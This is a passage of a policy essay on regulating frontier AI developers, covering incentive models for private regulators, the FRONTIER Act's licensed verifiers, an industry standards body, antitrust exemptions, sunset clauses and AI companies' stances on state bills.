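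In a market with only a few developers, competition among private regulators can even increase a developer's influence over its regulator. If five regulators had one customer each, any of them would lose all its income when its customer left.

### A model of the incentives

How the government rewards private regulators may matter as much as how many it licenses. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model of how to reward them. In the model, a private regulator decides whether to invest in good testing tools. AI companies see its decision, then either develop their models safely or cut corners to move faster.

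The interesting case is one in which companies behave safely only if the regulator is good. In the main example, good tools cost the regulator 1 unit and catch an unsafe company 60 percent of the time. A poor regulator spends nothing extra and catches nobody. The government can pay 1.2 units for each company regulated, in one of two ways:

| Payment rule | Good regulator's profit | Poor regulator's profit |
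|---|---|---|
| A bounty for catching an unsafe company | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| A regular payment, withdrawn if the regulator misses an unsafe company | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail to keep companies safe, although they seem efficient because the government pays only for results. A good regulator deters its companies from unsafe behavior, so it has no violations to catch and loses money on its tools. Regulators therefore stop investing in good tools, and companies go back to cutting corners. With the regular payment, which the paper calls a vigilant incentive, a good regulator earns money because its companies are safe. A poor regulator loses the payment because it fails to notice that its companies are unsafe. The payment only has to be larger than the extra cost of good tools, which is 1 unit here.

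In the simulations, vigilant incentives led many regulators to invest, though some grew complacent once companies had become safe. Bova and colleagues also compared the market with direct government regulation, which deterred unsafe behavior more thoroughly but slowed companies down when the risk was low enough for society to prefer speed. They concluded that the market balanced safety and speed better. This result depends partly on their assumption that a government regulator would always keep up its effort, even where it did no good.

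Bova and colleagues' model leaves out the main objection to regulatory markets, that companies can shop for an easy regulator, because it assigns companies to regulators. They expect that if the market set prices, companies would probably pay more to regulators they thought would treat them favorably. They discuss regulatory capture but don't model it. Their simulations have 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, far more than there are at the frontier.

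However, the argument against bounties applies in a market of any size, as long as companies can see how good their regulator is and adjust to it. The alternative is demanding, because the government can withdraw a payment only if it finds out what the regulator missed. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, back-checks provided this information.

### How the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work

The July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would turn much of this theory into law. It would give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write rules for licensing IVOs.

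An applicant for a license would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would get companies to correct problems, how it would keep up with new technology, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

The bill lets the Under Secretary largely define independence, but the rules must at least require verifiers to report their funding sources and audit the ties of their own staff and leaders. The independence rule could be the hardest to write, because so many of today's assessors have ties to the developers that a strict rule might leave nobody to license, while a loose one would allow the conflicts of interest it was meant to stop.

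Each company in the top tier would have to hire a licensed verifier of its choice, starting a year after the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier with room for a client. If nobody obtained a license, the duty would never begin. But a single verifier with room for one client would start the one-year period for all the companies.

The bill doesn't specify how companies should pay their verifiers. It bans the auditors who check middle-tier companies from taking fees that depend on their findings, but it has no such ban for verifiers. The Under Secretary could add one through the conflict-of-interest rules, or Congress could easily add one to the bill by copying the sentence that covers auditors.

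Verifiers would have a right to unredacted documents, records and systems. They would also have an express right of access to staff, which auditors in Illinois lack. A company could impose security rules on verifiers if the rules were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. Verifiers would have to describe any serious limits on their access in their reports.

The verifier would assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", including for risks from models that the company uses only internally. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

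That definition could favor the market leader. A model with a billion users has far greater expected benefits than the same model with a million, but the risk of a catastrophe may be similar, since one malicious user could be enough to cause one. A verifier could therefore accept more risk from the more popular model. A fixed limit on catastrophic risk would avoid this, though officials would have to justify the limit they chose.

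**What happens next.** The verifier would report at least every six months, and the steps after each report have short deadlines:

1. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company cannot hold it back.
2. The company has 14 days to describe to the verifier how it has responded or will respond to the recommendations.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
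4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a redacted copy and sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion.

The verifier would have to report within seven days any new information that overturned an earlier conclusion. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

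The verifier itself could not block a release. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to decide by rule when a company must correct a problem. Until those rules exist, it is unclear what would happen to a company that promised weak corrections and received a bad opinion. The system avoids the delay that a license would impose on developers, but a careless incumbent might be able to keep operating despite bad reports.

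### How a verifier loses its license

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license in any of these cases:

- its plan was materially misleading, or it departed seriously from the plan;
- it lost its independence from the industry;
- new technology made its methods obsolete;
- it broke its duties under the law;
- models that it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe.

In the last case, a verifier could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the company failed to make. This works much like a vigilant incentive, because the verifier is penalized for problems it missed, not for those it reported.

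As in the mathematical model, someone has to discover what the verifier missed. The bill lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time to check earlier findings. Regular reassessments could provide the back-checks that worked in Gujarat, but the new office would need money to carry them out.

Revocation matters more because verifiers would face few other penalties. If a model assessed by a licensed verifier caused a catastrophe, only people who were seriously injured, or representatives of those killed or seriously injured, could sue the verifier, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Owners of destroyed property could not sue the verifier.

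Without this immunity, few groups might apply, because a verifier with 30 employees could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster. But the credit rating agencies had similar protection. Congress could instead make verifiers liable for negligence up to a limit, such as three years of fees. They could probably insure against that amount, and an insurer would have its own reasons to check their work.

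Daniel King, who works on AI at the Foundation for American Innovation and supports the bill, expects competition to reward good verifiers. He argues that no developer wants a verifier that is known to be slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. He is probably right about speed and price. But a developer has less reason to want a verifier known for finding problems, unless the developer's customers read the published reports and ask who wrote them.

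The bill has two modest provisions to help new verifiers enter the market. Licensed verifiers could subcontract parts of an assessment, so a small biology group could take part without its own license. Each year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report on the number of verifiers, their capacity, barriers to entry and threats to their independence.

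### Choosing a verifier or being assigned one

Each version of this legislation includes verifiers, but Congress has not settled who should choose or oversee them. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the discussion draft of June 2026, gave a central role to the US government's testing center. According to King, the draft would also have displaced state laws on the development of AI models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that provision. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, moved licensing to the Under Secretary and would displace only state rules on subjects such as audits, verification, transparency and incident reports. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the June draft "net-negative as written" and the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced."

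In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, proposed a revision that would guarantee evaluators access and have the government assign them. The July text already gives verifiers a right of access and backs it with fines of up to $1 million a day, so government assignment would be the larger change.

It would stop companies from replacing a strict verifier with a lenient one, and a verifier would not have to please a company to keep its business. New verifiers could also get their first client without knowing anyone at Google or OpenAI.

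Having the government assign verifiers to companies would give up much of what Hadfield and Clark wanted from a market. Verifiers could not win customers by being faster or cheaper, and someone else would have to set the price. The government could also help or punish particular companies by sending a friendly verifier to one and a hostile one to another. That is a realistic worry after the White House's recent involvement in the work of the federal testing center.

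A compromise would be for the Under Secretary to draw three qualified verifiers at random, publish their names, let the company strike one, and then pick one of the remaining two at random. The company could then avoid a verifier that had just worked for its closest rival. With so few verifiers, the first draw might often include all of them, but neither the company nor the Under Secretary could choose the final one.

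### The standards body that three companies are planning

The leading companies have begun building their own alternative, a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private regulator of American brokerage firms. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the project in a September 15 statement.

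Most other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing the body before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies plan to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The Chinese news service 界面新闻's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic的人工智能安全组织正逐步成型* (2026) reported that the name, Standards Authority for Frontier AI, was still tentative.

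Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight. Another Chinese report, 财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), links their change of course to stalled federal regulation. The June draft had run into the fight over state laws, and the FRONTIER Act was still in committee. President Trump's call for self-policing gave the companies another reason not to wait for Congress.

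Without government oversight, a private AI standards body modeled on FINRA would lack the most important part of that model. FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them and fines those that break the rules. But firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, generally has to approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. If the AI body had no public authority above it, a company that disliked a decision could leave.

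The companies have not said publicly what standards the body would set or what it would accredit. Amodei's call suggests that it would set standards for testing and auditing. If it also accredited auditors, the three companies would have a say in who could audit them.

It is also unclear who else would help write the standards. The three reported founders do not include Meta, xAI, Amazon, Mistral, or any start-up, university or Chinese developer. The founders' best models are all closed, so their standard could easily include duties, such as monitoring users, that open-weight developers cannot perform. 财联社 considers it an open question whether the wider industry will accept the body.

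Even a voluntary standard could gain legal force. The FRONTIER Act would require a company's framework to explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches", much as California's law does. If three companies wrote the only detailed standard for frontier AI, courts, auditors and licensed verifiers would probably measure newcomers against it.

The body could also set its standards too low. Its founders would decide how much testing their own products needed, and legislators might see a weak standard with an official-sounding name and conclude that they no longer had to act. Standards that are too low seem at least as likely as standards that are too strict, because the companies can leave.

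The proposals differ most in the public's power to overrule private decisions:

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who pays the assessor | Who picks the assessor | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's market | Government sets the outcome; private regulators choose the methods | The developer | The developer | Government, by suspending or revoking a license |
| Ball's voluntary version | Private bodies | Presumably the developer | The developer, if it opts in | A government commission, by revoking a license |
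| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department sets minimum rules; each verifier proposes its own methods | Presumably the developer | The developer; the government under Trahan's revision | The Under Secretary can order a new assessment or revoke a license; the Secretary can suspend a model |
| Planned industry body | Presumably its member companies | Not announced | Not announced | Reportedly no government body |

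Before the body launches, the companies could reduce the risk of entrenchment by giving seats to open-weight developers and to companies that use AI, limiting the founders to a minority of votes, and publishing drafts for comment. They could also ask Congress for a federal agency with the same power over the body that the Securities and Exchange Commission has over FINRA.

### An antitrust exemption

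Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses can break antitrust law, even if they mean well. Ball notes that frontier developers could save research time and computing power by sharing what they learn about safety, but that sharing it directly carries this legal risk. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Adam Schiff (D-California) proposed an antitrust exemption for cooperation on AI safety. Critics say it would permit a cartel.

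The seriousness of the charge depends on what the companies could agree to. Sharing warnings about new ways to break safeguards helps everyone's customers and takes nothing from rivals, especially if companies outside the group get the warnings too. Agreeing to deny computing power to a developer that had not met the group's standard would be an ordinary boycott. The companies could easily justify it on safety grounds, and the excluded developer might be unable to show that the standard was unreasonable.

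Established companies have used private standards groups to keep out competitors. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited new members to a private fire-safety association to vote against approving plastic conduit in its model electrical code. Many states and cities adopted that code as law. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law could apply to the steel makers. A broad antitrust exemption for AI safety standards could take that remedy away from a start-up excluded in the same way.

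An exemption may not be necessary for sharing information. Ball suggests that a government or a private governance body could act as an intermediary, collecting what each company knows and passing on what the others need. A licensed verifier could do this too, if it removed trade secrets first.

Agreements to slow down are a harder problem. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all believed that a new ability was dangerous, each might be willing to hold back its model for two months only if the others did the same. Such an agreement might do more for safety than any other they could make. But it would also be an agreement among competitors to limit what they sell, as cartels do, and customers would have to keep paying for older models in the meantime.

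Congress could exempt developers from antitrust law when they share information about threats, test results and safety methods, as long as any developer could join the sharing arrangement on equal terms. An agreement to delay a release would need advance approval from the Justice Department, a published explanation and a fixed end date. Agreements on prices or customers, and agreements to refuse to deal with a rival, would stay illegal.

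## Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. It is meant to prevent one cause of entrenchment, which is rules that stay in force after the reason for them is gone. Once large companies have paid to comply with a rule, they may prefer to keep it, and a newcomer then has little hope of getting it repealed. With a sunset clause, the rule's supporters have to win a new vote to keep it.

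The effect of a sunset clause depends on whether it applies to the duties on developers, the body that enforces them, or the displacement of state law by federal law (preemption).

### One law with three end dates

Under the June 2026 discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the duties to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed verifiers would end three years after enactment. So would the statute establishing the US testing center and the ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Only the whistleblower protection had no end date.

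Suppose Congress had passed the draft on January 1, 2027. Lab A has $20 billion in yearly revenue. Lab B had $80 million in 2026 and doubles its revenue every year.

| Date | Change | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | States can no longer enforce laws on AI development | Stops owing California a safety framework | Stops owing California a summary of its training data |
| January 2028 | Federal framework and verifier duties begin | Publishes a framework and hires a verifier | Reports only on new models and incidents |
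| January 2029 | Government sends Congress its second yearly review | Has had two rounds of verification | Still below the $500 million threshold |
| January 2030 | Duties, enforcement body and preemption all end | Goes back to state laws | Crosses the threshold, with $640 million in 2029 revenue |

The heaviest duties would have applied for only two of the three years, or about four rounds of verification. The federal duties were due to end on the day Lab B qualified for them, so it would have spent 2029 deciding whether to prepare for them. If Congress let everything expire, Illinois would require Lab B to hire an auditor by about April 2030.

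The three expiries have quite different effects, which are easier to see if only one of them happens in January 2030:

| What expires | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| The duties | Owes nothing, and states can't fill the gap | Competes with a rival that no longer pays for verification |
| The enforcement body | Still owes a framework, but no office licenses verifiers or reads reports | Has no office to ask what the rules require |
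| The preemption | Follows federal and state rules together | Does the same, at a greater cost relative to its revenue |

If ten states each added $1 million a year in paperwork, the total would be 0.05 percent of Lab A's revenue and 1.6 percent of Lab B's. Some state laws also cover companies far smaller than Lab B. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) notes that California's training-data law has no size threshold, so it applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the leading labs. A start-up therefore has more to lose than Google if preemption expires, and the incumbents would gain more than start-ups if the duties expired.

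Ending the enforcement body would probably not close the testing center, which already operates without a statute of its own. But the center would lose the power to charge fees and the higher pay scale for technical experts that the draft would give it.

### The case for an end date

Legislators writing AI rules know they will get some things wrong. Training compute may stop being a good sign of danger, or a required test may become useless because every model passes it. A sunset clause makes an obsolete rule expire unless Congress renews it. Repealing a permanent rule requires assembling a majority against opposition from anyone who profits from the rule, which might include incumbents as well as the auditors and verifiers whose income depends on it.

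The law professor Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws are especially suitable for newly recognized risks, because lawmakers can act on what they know and decide again when they know more.

Whether an end date is worth having depends on the chance that the rule will turn out badly. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an AI rule becomes harmful within three years. Keeping a harmful rule costs society 5 units, and losing a useful one costs 3. If Congress deadlocks at the end of the three years:

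- a permanent rule stays, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5;
- a rule with a sunset clause disappears, at an expected cost of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

The permanent rule is better here, but a sunset clause would be better if the chance that the rule is harmful were above 37.5 percent. Congress's tendency to deadlock doesn't change this threshold, because it raises both costs in the same proportion.

This calculation assumes that useful and harmful rules are equally hard to renew, which is doubtful when some affected companies have far more influence than others.

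### Who turns up at each renewal

In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), the law professor Rebecca Kysar argues that sunset clauses in the US tax code encourage lobbying. A company that benefits from an expiring tax break has to lobby Congress to renew it before each deadline, and legislators may welcome the attention and campaign money this brings. The research tax credit fits her argument. Congress created it as a temporary measure in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015.

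Sunset clauses need not increase total lobbying spending, because a three-year benefit is worth less than a permanent one and a company should be willing to pay less for each renewal. But some of the expense is fixed. If each renewal costs a company $2 million in staff, lawyers and studies, that is 2.5 percent of Lab B's revenue when it earns $80 million and 0.01 percent of Lab A's. Lab B might skip a renewal, while Lab A would take part in every one and could use each to propose new wording.

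Sunset clauses can favor incumbents, who will work to renew rules that shelter them and can usually let rules that restrain them expire just by delaying renewal.

A useful rule can also lapse without industry opposition. In 2006 Congress created a three-year program to regulate security at chemical plants that terrorists might target, and then kept extending it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, which the main chemical trade association also wanted. One senator blocked it, and the government lost its power to inspect about 3,200 high-risk sites.

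The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which AI companies rely on, has run into similar trouble. It lets companies exchange warnings about threats without breaking antitrust law. It lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had helped delay a long-term renewal. The dispute was more about the agency than about sharing warnings, but companies still could not count on the protection. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law was due to expire again at the end of the fiscal year unless Congress acted.

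According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, the June AI draft would have extended that law to 2035. The draft's sponsors evidently saw the drawbacks of renewing that law frequently, yet they gave frontier AI oversight only three years.

### What state sunset laws achieved

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen US states had one by 1981. Under a typical law, an agency or licensing board closes on a set date unless the legislature renews it after a review.

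Common Cause, a citizens' group that had campaigned for state sunset laws, surveyed their results in 1982. It found that states had reviewed close to 1,500 agencies, abolished almost one in five, changed almost a third, and kept fewer than half with little or no change. These figures may overstate the laws' effect, because many of the abolished bodies were small or inactive, and a survey cannot show how many would have closed anyway.

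Richard Kearney, a political scientist who surveyed the states again for a 1990 article, found that about a dozen had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Reviews took up a great deal of legislators' time and often saved little money. Texas kept its system, which has abolished about 40 agencies since the late 1970s and merged about 50 more into others. The Texas commission that runs the reviews estimates that they have saved roughly $1 billion, but it has an interest in reporting a high figure.

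Occupational licensing is the closest parallel to the entrenchment critique, because a license protects the people who already have one. In *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in about 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation, although many states held sunset reviews of licensing boards during that time. Alabama's licensing of barbers, one of the eight, lapsed in 1983, and the state brought it back 30 years later.

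This is fairly strong evidence that sunset clauses rarely remove entry barriers. Licensed workers have a clear reason to attend a review, while customers and would-be competitors mostly stay away. Frontier AI is somewhat different because its customers include banks, airlines and governments that can afford to attend, but start-ups that haven't been founded yet still can't testify.

### From a ten-year moratorium to a three-year ban

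In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the provision. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the provision would have replaced those state laws with "essentially nothing", which makes it the clearest case of preemption without duties. Its ten-year limit would have offered little protection, since the leading models of 2025 were already out of date a year later.

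Supporters of preemption often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access. The Center for American Progress replies that the 1998 law covered one well-defined activity, gave clear guidelines and had an end date. The original ban was to last three years, as in the June AI draft, but Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. A narrow ban on taxes is not much like a ban on AI safety laws, but the companies that benefited from it had the same reason to keep returning to Congress that AI companies would have.

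After the Senate vote, President Trump called for a single federal standard in November 2025 and followed with an executive order a month later. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) describes both steps and argues that displacing state laws will still take a bipartisan deal in Congress.

The June draft limited preemption to three years, which Trahan's office said would force Congress to stay engaged as the technology and the case law changed. But the sponsors wrote, in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that the framework must be "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities." These aims conflict, because preemption enacted in January 2027 would have expired in January 2030, under a different president and a different Congress.

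Ending the duties and the preemption on the same day would keep companies from escaping all oversight if Congress deadlocked, because states could enforce their own safety laws again. It would also give companies that wanted one national rule a reason to bargain for a good one. However, lawyers might dispute whether the old state laws would revive automatically, because the draft barred states from keeping such laws in effect.

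But each section had its own sunset clause, so Congress could have renewed the preemption and let the federal duties lapse. Incumbents' lobbyists would have good reason to ask for that. One sentence in the law could prevent it by ending preemption whenever the federal duties end.

Three years would also have given Congress little time to learn how the law was working. The draft required a yearly report to Congress, starting on January 1, 2028, on gaps in the government's powers and on definitions that needed updating. In the example above, the first report would have been due on the same day as the first frameworks, so it could not have covered how they worked. The third would have been due on the day the law expired, so only the second could have given Congress evidence in time, and it would have covered a single year.

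An early expiry date is especially bad for an enforcement body. Bullock argues that government can't build expertise in AI in days or even months, so it should start early. The June draft would have given the testing center $100 million a year, but an engineer thinking of leaving OpenAI for the center would have seen that its statute was due to expire. Staff who expect to need another job in three years may also be more careful not to offend the companies that could hire them.

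The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a longer term, ending its testing program after seven years unless Congress renews it. Because the Department of Energy would have to update its plan for permanent oversight every year, Congress would receive several rounds of evidence before the deadline. But the bill's compute threshold would probably be obsolete well before then.

### Permanent preemption in the FRONTIER Act

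The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the June draft, has no sunset clause for its duties, its enforcement office or its preemption of state law. Only its emergency orders expire automatically. According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors reworked the draft over seven weeks and narrowed the preemption. They replaced a broad three-year ban on state laws with a narrower one that has no end date.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of July 2026 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. States could still pass general laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The meaning of "new" is unclear. California could argue that its 2025 law is not new, while a developer could argue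 that any duty beyond the federal ones is new.

The preemption would also begin too early. It has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and the top tier would wait even longer for a licensed verifier. Until then, states could not enforce their own versions of these duties. One supporter of the bill, quoted by Capitol Releases, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Congress could do this by ending each state duty only when the matching federal duty begins.

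The lack of an end date matters most if the federal rules are weak. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If those were lax, OpenAI and Google could rely on them indefinitely, and neither California nor New York could require more. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a similar complaint about the June draft. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, he said that the draft takes the present floor for state AI laws and "turns it into a federal ceiling". The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects, which weakens the objection, but its ceiling would be permanent, which strengthens it.

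Congress could instead preserve stronger state laws. The federal rules would then be a minimum, and a state could still require, for instance, that every framework name a test result that would stop a release. If Congress later weakened the federal duties or let them lapse, the state laws would remain in force, so incumbents would gain much less from capturing the federal office.

The cost would fall on companies that have to track several sets of rules, but it is smaller than it first appears because the main state laws apply their heavier duties only above $500 million in revenue. A harder problem is deciding which law is stronger, since the answer can differ by company. Illinois would require an audit of the bank in the earlier example, which has high revenue but spends little on AI, and the federal bill would not. The federal bill would require an audit of Lab B, which spends about $1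 billion a year on AI, even when its yearly revenue was still $80 million, while Illinois would not.

Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by comparing the laws duty by duty and applying the stricter one to each company. A start-up would still need a lawyer to work out which duty that was. The federal office could reduce this expense by publishing a single list of the duties that apply to companies of each size.

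### Reviews that leave the rule in force

A scheduled review makes officials reconsider a rule but doesn't end it. California's frontier law, for example, will stay in force whether or not legislators act on the yearly recommendations about its definitions. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for frameworks at least once a year, and Congress would get a yearly report on the market for verifiers. The EU's AI Act has no general end date either, but the European Commission must evaluate it every four years from 2029.

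DLA Piper describes a recent Virginia law that directs officials to assess whether a system of independent verification organizations would work, and places no duties on developers. This avoids creating a barrier to entry by mistake, but it provides no protection in the meantime.

Officials can complete a scheduled review without changing anything. Since 1980 the Regulatory Flexibility Act has required federal agencies to review, within ten years, rules that heavily burden many small businesses. In a 2007 study of regulatory reviews at nine agencies, the Government Accountability Office found that reviews required by law mostly led to no change, while reviews that agencies chose to do led to changes more often. Some of the unchanged rules were presumably good, but an agency required to review its own rule has little reason to look for faults.

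The two approaches compare as follows:

| | Sunset clause | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Companies know when the rule ends but not what will follow | Companies know the rule continues but not when it might change |
| Investment in compliance | Falls as the end date approaches | Can be spread over many years |
| If lawmakers deadlock | The rule ends, even if it is useful | The rule stays, even if it is harmful |
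| Who has to win a vote | Supporters of the rule | Critics of the rule |

The effect on investment could be large. Suppose a company can build a $3 million testing laboratory that lasts six years. The laboratory costs $500,000 a year if the duty to test also lasts six years, but $1.5 million a year if the duty lasts two, as in the June draft. With the shorter duty, the company may do the minimum until the law expires. Auditors and verifiers face the same choice about training staff. Frontier AI already has too few auditors and verifiers, and a short law would give new firms little reason to enter the market.

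For frontier AI, it is probably best to make the duties and the enforcement body permanent and set an end date only for the preemption of state law. Companies that want a single national rule would then have to return to Congress and show that the federal system works. If Congress deadlocked, the public would have more protection, though smaller developers would face more paperwork until lawmakers agreed. An independent review, published a year before the deadline, would give start-ups and researchers some of the evidence that large companies can pay to gather. The history of the internet tax ban suggests that the preemption might well become permanent, but its supporters would have to defend the federal rules several times first.

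Technical rules need more frequent review than statutes. Congress could require the Under Secretary to reissue each rule every three years, after taking public comments and explaining why the rule is still needed. If the Under Secretary missed the deadline, the old rule would stay in force, and any developer it covered could ask a court to order the Under Secretary to decide, which a court cannot do when Congress fails to vote on a statute.

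## What companies' support and opposition show

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315, the Illinois law that will require them to pay for an outside audit every year. The state House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Critics of oversight can cite the endorsements as evidence that the law helps the companies, since companies seldom ask for rules that hurt them. Supporters can cite the same endorsements as proof that the rules are reasonable. Both interpretations rest on guesses about motives, and a company could have at least three for backing such a law.

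### Three reasons to back a rule

If a leading company wants oversight to hold back competitors, it is likely to favor licenses, which slow newcomers down, and low thresholds, because high ones exempt the rivals it hopes to burden.

A company that supports oversight may be sincerely worried about its own technology. If so, it should accept duties that bind it, including expensive ones, and keep accepting them as enforcement approaches.

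A company may expect some regulation whatever it does, and fear a worse version. Such a company would probably back mild rules, ask Congress to override state laws, and oppose strict bills until legislators weaken them.

A company's endorsement of a mild law does little to show whether it wants barriers to competitors, is sincerely concerned about risk, or fears a worse law. Suppose an observer initially considers these three motives equally likely, and guesses that the chances of a company endorsing a law like California's SB 53 are 50, 90 and 80 percent, respectively. After an endorsement, the probabilities of the three motives become 23, 41 and 36 percent. Support for a license would be more revealing. If the chances of backing one were 80, 50 and 10 percent, the probabilities after a company backed it would be 57, 36 and 7 percent. The inputs are invented, but any plausible ones would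 also show that companies' positions on strict proposals deserve the closest attention.

### The record by bill

A dash in the table means that a company's own position is unclear. Many companies speak mainly through trade groups.

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta and Google | Andreessen Horowitz | Trade groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Hesitant support after amendments | Opposed | Both opposed | Opposed | Mostly opposed |
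| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Endorsed | Did not endorse; asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European terms | Meta called the signed law a positive step | Critical | Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress opposed |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Criticized the June version, supported the signed one | Supported the signed version | — | Opposed | AI Alliance advertised against it |
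| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Supported | Supported | — | — | TechNet objected to the audits |
| Draft Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Opposed preemption without a rigorous federal law | Published its own federal proposal | — | — | TechNet welcomed it |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Circulated a draft of its own | — | — | — | TechNet asked for a federal framework and praised the June draft |

SB 1047 was the strictest of the state bills and therefore the best test of whether leading companies want regulation that keeps out competitors. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should make such rules, although Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency 15 months earlier. Google also opposed it, and Meta said the bill would discourage open releases. If these companies had wanted barriers to competition, they should have welcomed the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI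 was then a late challenger, said California should probably pass it.

Anthropic cautiously supported California's AI bill only after legislators had dropped a planned state agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurs. In a letter to Governor Newsom, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" but that "we are not certain of this" (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). Anthropic had asked for the agency to be removed, which a company seeking regulation to keep out competitors would be unlikely to do.

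More than a hundred start-up founders from the Y Combinator network opposed SB 1047, although its $100 million cost threshold would have exempted nearly all of them. Many built products on other companies' models and worried that Meta would stop releasing its model weights. So a small company's opposition does not show that a bill would burden it directly.

Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The law placed little extra burden on Anthropic, which had been publishing a safety policy since 2023. Anthropic also asked for provisions that would have burdened it more, requiring developers to disclose more detail about their tests and allowing regulators to update the rules. Trade groups whose members included much larger companies opposed the bill, according to AiNews' *Anthropic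 Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned in June 2025 that, under New York's RAISE Act, multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could threaten smaller companies. The sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, answered that the bill covered only the largest developers. Anthropic supported the act after the governor arranged to rewrite it along the lines of California's law, and Amodei now lists it among the laws the company helped to pass. This sequence is consistent with Anthropic supporting the rewritten act to avoid a stricter law, but also with an honest preference for requiring publication over banning unreasonably risky releases.

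In Illinois the two companies were at first backing rival bills, Munis (2026) reported in April. OpenAI's, SB 3444, would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Both companies later supported SB 315, even though TechNet, a lobbying group of technology executives, objected that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. According to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told state senators that Illinois, California and New York could create a de facto national direction. OpenAI did not need to accept even a mandate limited to compliance audits to get uniform rules, so its support is some evidence of good faith.

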